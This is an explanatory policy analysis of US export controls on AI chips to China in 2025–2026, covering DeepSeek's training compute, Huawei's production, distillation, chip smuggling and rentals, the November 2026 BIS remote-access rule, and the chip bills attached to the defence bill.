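In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because of "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer computing operations in training. The company planned to fix this with more pre-training. It based its estimates of the model's running costs on H800s, a chip Nvidia had stopped selling to China two years earlier.

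Epoch AI's estimates of training computing give an idea of the shortfall.

| Model | Release | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 used about 18 times as much computing as DeepSeek's V3.1, and Grok 4 nearly 140 times as much, though Epoch calls its figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative. Grok 4 also scored lower than GPT-5 despite using several times the computing, so more chips don't guarantee a better model. But the total computing behind DeepSeek's models hardly changed in eight months, because the company kept improving the same base model instead of training a larger one. With plenty of chips, a company would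 probably have improved its existing model and trained a larger one too.

V4 Pro was larger. DeepSeek gave it 49 billion active parameters and trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb:

6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations

This is nearly three times V3's total but a seventh of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which CAISI found it roughly equalled. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months, as Egan reported, ordinary progress since GPT-5 explains a factor of two. The remaining factor of 3.5 could come from unusually good engineering, learning from American models' answers, or an error in the estimate for GPT-5.

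Nobody outside DeepSeek knows for certain which chips it used for this work. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using thousands of banned Blackwell chips. Smugglers had allegedly installed them in data centres in other countries, waited for inspectors to leave, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea "farfetched", though it said it followed up every tip. Two months later a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how the government got this information.

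The accusation is still unproven, but it became more believable in March 2026, when prosecutors in the Super Micro case described dummy servers that were allegedly also meant to fool inspectors. If it is true, V4 is evidence that companies can get around the controls, but not much evidence of how well a company could do without American chips.

### Chips for serving users

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that an American model cost 35 per cent less to use than DeepSeek's best model, for similar performance. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests. Its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more, depending on the test. V4 Pro's prices seem to support the critics, who expected Chinese companies to serve users as cheaply as American ones.

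However, a low price does not show how many users a company can serve. When DeepSeek released V4, it said that a shortage of high-end computing power severely limited the Pro version's capacity, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume later in the year. The company is unlikely to have announced a shortage it did not have, and such a shortage is close to what supporters of the controls had predicted.

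The chip shortage limits a Chinese developer less abroad if it publishes its model's weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own hardware. CAISI, for example, ran V4 on H200s and B200s, which DeepSeek could not lawfully import without permission. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, according to NIST. A Chinese model can therefore spread abroad on American chips while its developer turns customers away at home. The shortage helps limit AI use inside China but does much less to keep Chinese models out of other markets.

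### How much could Huawei make?

In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its output for 2025. With the TPP of each chip at about 12,500, against 15,820 for the H100, that is equivalent to:

600,000 × 12,500 ÷ 15,820 ≈ 474,000 H100s

Memory was likely to be the tightest limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 600,000 chips would need 4.8 million stacks. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, the main Chinese maker of this memory, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. Huawei would have to take the rest from foreign memory it had stockpiled before the December 2024 controls, or get it illegally.

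Huawei also designed its own memory for the Ascend 950 series. The first chip in the series, the 950PR, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 8,000. That is about a third less than the 910C, and its memory bandwidth of 1.6 trillion bytes a second is half the 910C's. A company that can freely buy advanced manufacturing and memory does not normally replace a chip with a slower one. Huawei may have accepted the lower performance to make more chips, and it promised a version with faster memory for the end of 2026.

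McGuire, who supports the controls, projected that Huawei would produce 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Nvidia's output was doubling, so Huawei would have had to double its own, from a very low level, just to keep pace.

The countries' shares of existing computing power were less lopsided. The United States had nearly three quarters of advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Epoch AI's data for that time put China's share at about 15 per cent. That count may miss Chinese companies' secret clusters and leaves out American-owned chips in other countries.

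The critics had also correctly predicted that Huawei would win Nvidia's customers. By August 2026, James reports, domestic chips dominated the Chinese market. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that the restrictions had prompted China to fix weak points in its supply chain. Huawei gained a protected market in which it could sell everything it made, but it still could not make nearly enough to meet demand. That shortfall determined how much computing power China had in 2026, though the protected market may matter more in the 2030s.

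The controls were only one cause of that shortage. Brookings points out that Chinese AI companies, especially startups, also have less money than American ones. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Without any controls, Chinese companies would still have bought fewer chips than American ones. But the three-million-chip orders for Nvidia's weaker graphics cards suggest that the largest Chinese companies had money they could not spend on better chips.

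### Training on American models' answers

Distillation is the most disputed explanation for the narrow gap. A developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a weaker "student" on its answers. This saves computing because the student does not have to find good answers by trial and error. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question to learn which worked, while a distilled model can learn from one good answer already produced on someone else's chips.

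Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents to see how common the practice was (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In an early case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's researchers described using OpenAI's models in 2025 to create and refine training material in other languages. By 2026 Chinese companies were selling software that automates the process.

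Much of this is ordinary practice, and distillation is legal. American companies do it too, mostly with their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing ones, with some exceptions. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason for the narrow gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Osmonbekov (2026) likewise reports, in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap*, that analysts did not think distillation was the only explanation.

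In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through some 24,000 fake accounts. At a generous estimate of 5,000 tokens each, that is 80 billion tokens, or about half a per cent of V3's pre-training data. Distillation on that scale cannot replace pre-training, but it could replace much of the reinforcement learning that follows, where a few hundred thousand good examples can make a large difference. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which had used 800,000 examples to train R1.

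If Chinese companies depended mainly on distillation, their models should do best on short questions with clear answers and worst on long, unfamiliar tasks. V4 Pro's results fit that pattern, but training towards public tests would produce it too, so the results can't show whether distillation was the cause. ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps) in June 2026. A company that only imitated other models should never take the lead, so Z.ai must have added something of its own.

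Critics of the controls can say that distillation lets China keep up without the chips, so the controls achieve little. Supporters can answer that a developer who must wait for an American model to copy will always be behind, and that distilled models still need chips to serve users. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

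### Smuggled and rented chips

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis, write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If they were H100s drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be:

1,500,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 1.07 million H100s

This is more than twice the computing power of the 910Cs that Huawei planned to make in 2026. It is also much higher than earlier estimates of smuggling would suggest, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Even if the true figure were half as large, banned American chips would have given China about as much computing power as Huawei's planned 910C production for the year.

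Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips abroad, usually legally. US officials began to map this trade after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rented chips would help explain how a company with few chips at home could train a model only three months behind.

If smuggled and rented chips account for much of the narrow gap, the controls have failed in a different way than most critics described in early 2025. Villasenor and others had argued that efficient methods made large numbers of advanced chips less important, but companies that go to such trouble to obtain them evidently still consider them important. A government that thinks chips matter less has reason to drop the controls, but if it thinks too many are getting through, it has reason to enforce them better.

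Published methods and talented engineers surely helped, but their contribution is harder to measure than that of chips, which can be counted. DeepSeek's methods were available to any Chinese company from January 2025, which may partly explain how Moonshot and Z.ai matched or overtook it. American companies could read the same papers, so openness alone does not explain why the gap narrowed. But it does make catching up cheaper, since a follower can skip the experiments that failed.

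In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) treats this as normal. Once one company has shown that something is possible, the cost of reproducing it falls as chips and algorithms improve, so more actors can afford it. Export controls raise that cost and delay reproduction, but their effect weakens over time even if the policy stays the same. On this view, the controls should be judged by whether they lengthened the lag and what the United States did with the time, so a lag of a few months is not in itself a sign of failure. The model is theoretical and does not estimate how many months of delay the controls have caused.

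Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that in November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. He expects the American lead, then three to six months, to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. These moves offered a chance to find out how much Chinese developers depended on the United States. If the lag grows that much while Chinese companies keep their engineers and their money, it will be good evidence that access to American chips and models had kept the lag small. The evidence would be weaker if American companies speed up at the same time, or if Chinese ones find new suppliers.

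tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want to know something else, namely what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down for the sake of safety. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation and espionage. A developer that learns mostly from American models would slow down when they did, whereas one with enough chips of its own could catch up. The measured lag is the same in both cases.

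## 2026: remote access, the formal repeal and the defence bill

By autumn 2026, much of the argument in Washington was about Chinese companies using American chips outside China. On 19 November BIS published a rule requiring licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS announced it would not enforce it. Two weeks later, congressional leaders cleared three chip bills for the annual defence bill, the NDAA.

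### The withdrawn draft

In May 2025 BIS had promised to replace the Diffusion Rule, but the administration did not have a draft until early 2026. The draft would have tied large chip orders to investment in the United States or to security guarantees. The administration withdrew it in March.

The draft resembled the Gulf agreements, in which the UAE had promised both to prevent diversion and to pay for data centres in the United States. A security guarantee can make smuggling harder if someone checks compliance, but a company that invests in a data centre in Texas can still lose track of its chips in Malaysia. If investment alone had been enough to win approval, the draft would have shared the weakness of the 15 per cent payment for the H20, which did not make any buyer safer to sell to.

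### Could Chinese subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips?

On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that the administration's enforcement decisions had in effect left no limits on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips. BIS responded on Sunday 31 May with guidance that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

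The confusion arose because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, distributors asked whether that requirement still applied.

Under the written regulations, a distributor would have needed a licence to sell 1,000 B200s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in January 2026. The 2023 rule had required one for such a sale, and so did the Diffusion Rule, which was still law. The only doubt was how much BIS had promised not to enforce.

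BIS says it enforced the requirement throughout. In May 2025, Baker McKenzie advised that companies could return to the rules in force before January. That advice supports BIS's position, since those rules included the limit on subsidiaries. But BIS had disowned the Diffusion Rule in a press release without repealing it, which gave sellers an excuse not to comply.

Administration officials argued for a week over whether they had opened the loophole by accident and whether companies had used it to send Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Tech Times. It is unclear how many chips were sold this way. Under BIS's position, sellers could face penalties for any unlicensed sales since November 2023.

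### Renting instead of importing

A Chinese company can also get the use of American chips without buying any. With remote access, a developer in Beijing sends code and training data to a data centre in Malaysia and downloads the finished model. DeepSeek's V3, at one byte for each of its 671 billion parameters, takes up 671 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, the download takes:

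671 gigabytes × 8 bits ÷ 1 gigabit a second ≈ 5,400 seconds, or an hour and a half

For years BIS did not regard supplying computing power over a network as an export. It advised in 2009 that its regulations did not cover this service, and confirmed that in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, a customer who only runs programs on someone else's machine receives no hardware, software or controlled technology. Even after BIS warned about military uses in May 2025, a Chinese company needed no permission to train an ordinary chatbot abroad.

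A reasonable argument for allowing rentals is that the chips stay in a country where American inspectors may be able to visit them, and the data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. The threat of being cut off works best against a company that needs the chips every day to serve its users. It is much weaker against a developer that rents chips to train a model, because the developer can download the model and keep it after the rental ends.

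### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, became the best-known example of these problems. US officials were investigating it on suspicion of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China, and the Commerce Department eventually blacklisted it. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties want to know why the blacklisting took so long and whether Nvidia influenced the investigators.

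Whether Megaspeed broke the law depends on what it did with the chips and who owned it. The table shows how the rules applied to a Singapore company with H100s.

| What the company does | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buys them for its own use | No licence | Licence, unless its parent is American |
| Buys them while a Chinese company owns it | Licence, normally refused | Licence |
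| Sends them on to China | Licence, normally refused | Licence |
| Rents 5,000 of them to Chinese companies for training chatbots | No licence | Licence, decided case by case |

A company in Singapore could therefore have served Chinese customers on a large scale without breaking American export rules, as long as it kept the chips outside China and had no Chinese parent. Evidence that Chinese developers used Megaspeed's chips would not by itself show smuggling.

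Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, a company the government has blacklisted. Blacklisting requires less proof than a criminal conviction, so it does not settle whether chips reached China or whether Nvidia knew. Nvidia has received subpoenas, but EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports that it is a witness in the criminal cases on chip smuggling, not their focus. In October, Nvidia publicly called the diversion of its chips "insignificant".

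The case became a political scandal partly because of Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November but was back in the post when he testified on 3 December. The relationship is not evidence of smuggling, but it gave senators a reason to ask whether Nvidia had checked Megaspeed as carefully as its other customers.

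In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. But Wiley describes the rule as "long-awaited", so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its content.

### Who wrote the November rule

BIS released the rule on 15 November, four days before it took effect. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

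Agencies rarely disclaim their own regulations like this. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The disclaimer suggests that the White House had taken over the matter from the Commerce Department while Congress was questioning the department's handling of Megaspeed. BIS may also have been trying to leave the responsibility with others.

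### Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It does not ban remote access, and BIS reviews licence applications case by case. BIS can limit rentals without declaring that every rental is an export because it regulates the chip's delivery according to its later use.

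The threshold is 12 million TPP, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,820 ≈ 760 H100s

About 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s would reach the same total. The limit is less than half the number of chips that the Diffusion Rule would have let one small buyer import each year without a licence.

At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, 760 H100s would need nearly five months to repeat V3's pre-training. A run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take the same chips more than ten years. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop unlicensed frontier training. But DeepSeek used only 512 H800s, about 8.1 million TPP, for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. A Chinese company that already has a good base model could still rent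 enough chips abroad, without a licence, to train it to reason.

BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a single system, so splitting a large rental among them does not avoid the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, sites that are not linked count separately, so 20 independent data centres could each rent out 700 H100s. Those 14,000 chips would be of little use for training one model, which needs fast connections between chips, but they could run models for a great many users. Although the rule aims to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, its treatment of unlinked sites limits training much more.

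The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after it has received its chips. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, then needs the licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. A company cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because it lacks the exemption that American export rules often give foreign products with only a small share of American content.

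Data centres that already rented more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is milder than a fine, but serious for any data centre that needs to keep buying American chips. The rule also contains claims about the legality of past rentals that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Data centres that relied on BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 would have a strong reason to contest them.

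The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what a shopper or a social-media user sees next. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption matters most for ByteDance, which owns TikTok and was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each used all of it, the computing power would be:

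628,000 ÷ 1.4 × 15,820 ≈ 7.1 billion TPP

This is almost 600 times the threshold. ByteDance also develops language models, and the same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next. To rely on the exemption, a data centre operator would need to know what its customer's programs do, which many cloud companies avoid finding out for privacy reasons.

Chinese companies may also still be able to rent chips located in the United States, because the requirement covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries.

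### Five countries instead of three tiers

The second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there, and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Companies with an American parent need no licence in the five countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

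All five were in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, along with more than 100 others. The new rule treats most of that tier the way the Diffusion Rule treated close allies.

| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where a local company needs a licence for large orders | Every country outside the top tier | Countries covered since 2023, plus the new five |
| Limit on a country's total | 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027 for most middle-tier countries | None |
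| American cloud companies abroad | At most 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | No such limit |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Permission needed to train the largest closed models | Licence needed above 760 H100s, except for recommender systems |
| Weights of closed models | Licence above 10^26 operations | No control |

A Polish data-centre company can now buy any number of H100s. A Brazilian company that wants 100,000 no longer has to share a national cap, but it must apply to BIS, while an American cloud company could install the same number in Brazil and only have to file a report. The 7 per cent limit, which Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded, no longer applies. Removing it answers the American cloud companies' main complaint about the Diffusion Rule but does not address Anthropic's worry that the United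 States might come to depend on overseas data centres.

The rule is also a much narrower defence against smuggling. A shell company in Singapore now needs BIS's approval before it receives any chips, which closes the route that smugglers had found easiest since May 2025. But smugglers can set up elsewhere, and BIS would have to notice before it could add the new country to the list. To get governments to help, the rule threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export-control system. A country that exports a lot to the United States would have to take these threats seriously.

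A third part concerns chip factories. TSMC had made dies for shell companies acting for Huawei, and BIS already required factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a controlled AI chip. The new rule removes some ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is located. This would make it harder for a Chinese company to order chips from TSMC through a design firm in Malaysia.

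### What the repeal changed

The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. It also restored the older licence requirements in their previous form, which should end the argument about Chinese subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's exception for companies that import chips to build into servers, as well as BIS's claim to authority over foreign-made chips wherever they are going. Without that claim, the new licence requirement might not have covered a chip sent directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

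The repeal removes a legal risk that exporters had faced since May 2025. A distributor can now ship H100s to Poland without breaking any rule, but one that did so in June 2025 probably still has to rely on BIS's promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, because a repeal does not normally legalise earlier shipments. BIS helped such companies by stating in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

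The rule took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Like the Diffusion Rule, it was issued as an interim final rule, so it may still change.

### The hearing of 3 December

The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, questioned Huang for more than three hours on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Scott cited reports that Chinese-owned companies had obtained diverted chips and that Chinese developers were remotely using other chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

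Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify selling chips to China. She said the main questions were how Nvidia had profited at the expense of national security and why the government had let it.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence" of this. Nvidia can no longer oppose tracking by arguing that there is no smuggling, though the admission does not establish the scale of the trade or Megaspeed's part in it.

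The committee then turned to the Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick had been due to testify on 10 December. He withdrew, offered a private interview, then agreed to a public hearing on 17 December (Faisal (2026), in *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*). The senators authorised a subpoena in case he did not appear (Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). They approved it by voice vote with no audible objection, although Republicans control the committee and Lutnick serves a Republican president.

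### Three bills in the defence package

Scott also gave the last approval needed to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the NDAA. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one is much more likely to become law than a separate bill.

The three had been moving towards the package since July, when Senator Jim Banks announced that the AI Overwatch Act was in the Senate's version of the defence bill. The House passed its own version that month by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). In November the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean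 NDAA* (2026) that the chip provisions would harm the American chip industry and that Congress should pass the defence bill without them.

By the hearing, Huang had apparently stopped opposing the AI Overwatch Act. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, and asked how he could now be in favour. Nvidia had less to lose by then, because it had stopped selling H200s to China. It had told investors to expect no revenue from the country, though it still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

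The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes that it will deny export licences for such chips, so the ban would change little at first. Its main effect would be to stop the president from trading Blackwell chips for Chinese concessions, as he apparently did with the H20. If the bill became law in December 2026, the 18 months would end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends.

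For weaker chips such as the H200, the July text required the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply, break the rules on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. It also prohibited blanket approvals, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By December the package gave Congress 30 days to block a licence. BIS had approved 879,868 chips by May 2026, and under this provision Congress would have learned of them before the licences were final, instead of reading about them in November. But a licence would still go ahead unless opponents could organise a majority within the 30 days.

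The act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, using language backed by the Republican senator Dave McCormick. This overlaps with the November rule, but BIS can rewrite a rule whenever the administration changes its policy. A law would also make it easier for BIS to rebut data centre operators that cite its earlier advice.

**The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Since either would be allowed, negotiators seem to have kept the flexibility of Huizenga's June amendment. Warren, who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

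**The MATCH Act** would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China, including those from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. The machines need regular maintenance, so limits on servicing can reduce output at factories that China has already built. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators changed the bill to let it do so with American permission.

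This is the bill most likely to strain relations with allies, since ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. It would also affect Huawei the most directly. The other two bills would limit how many American chips China can use, but would not stop Chinese factories from making replacements for them.

As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text of the defence bill, although Bloomberg had reported that they could do so that week. Both chambers would then have to pass it and Trump would have to sign it. In 2025 the GAIN AI Act passed the Senate but was dropped during negotiations, a stage these three bills had nearly completed.
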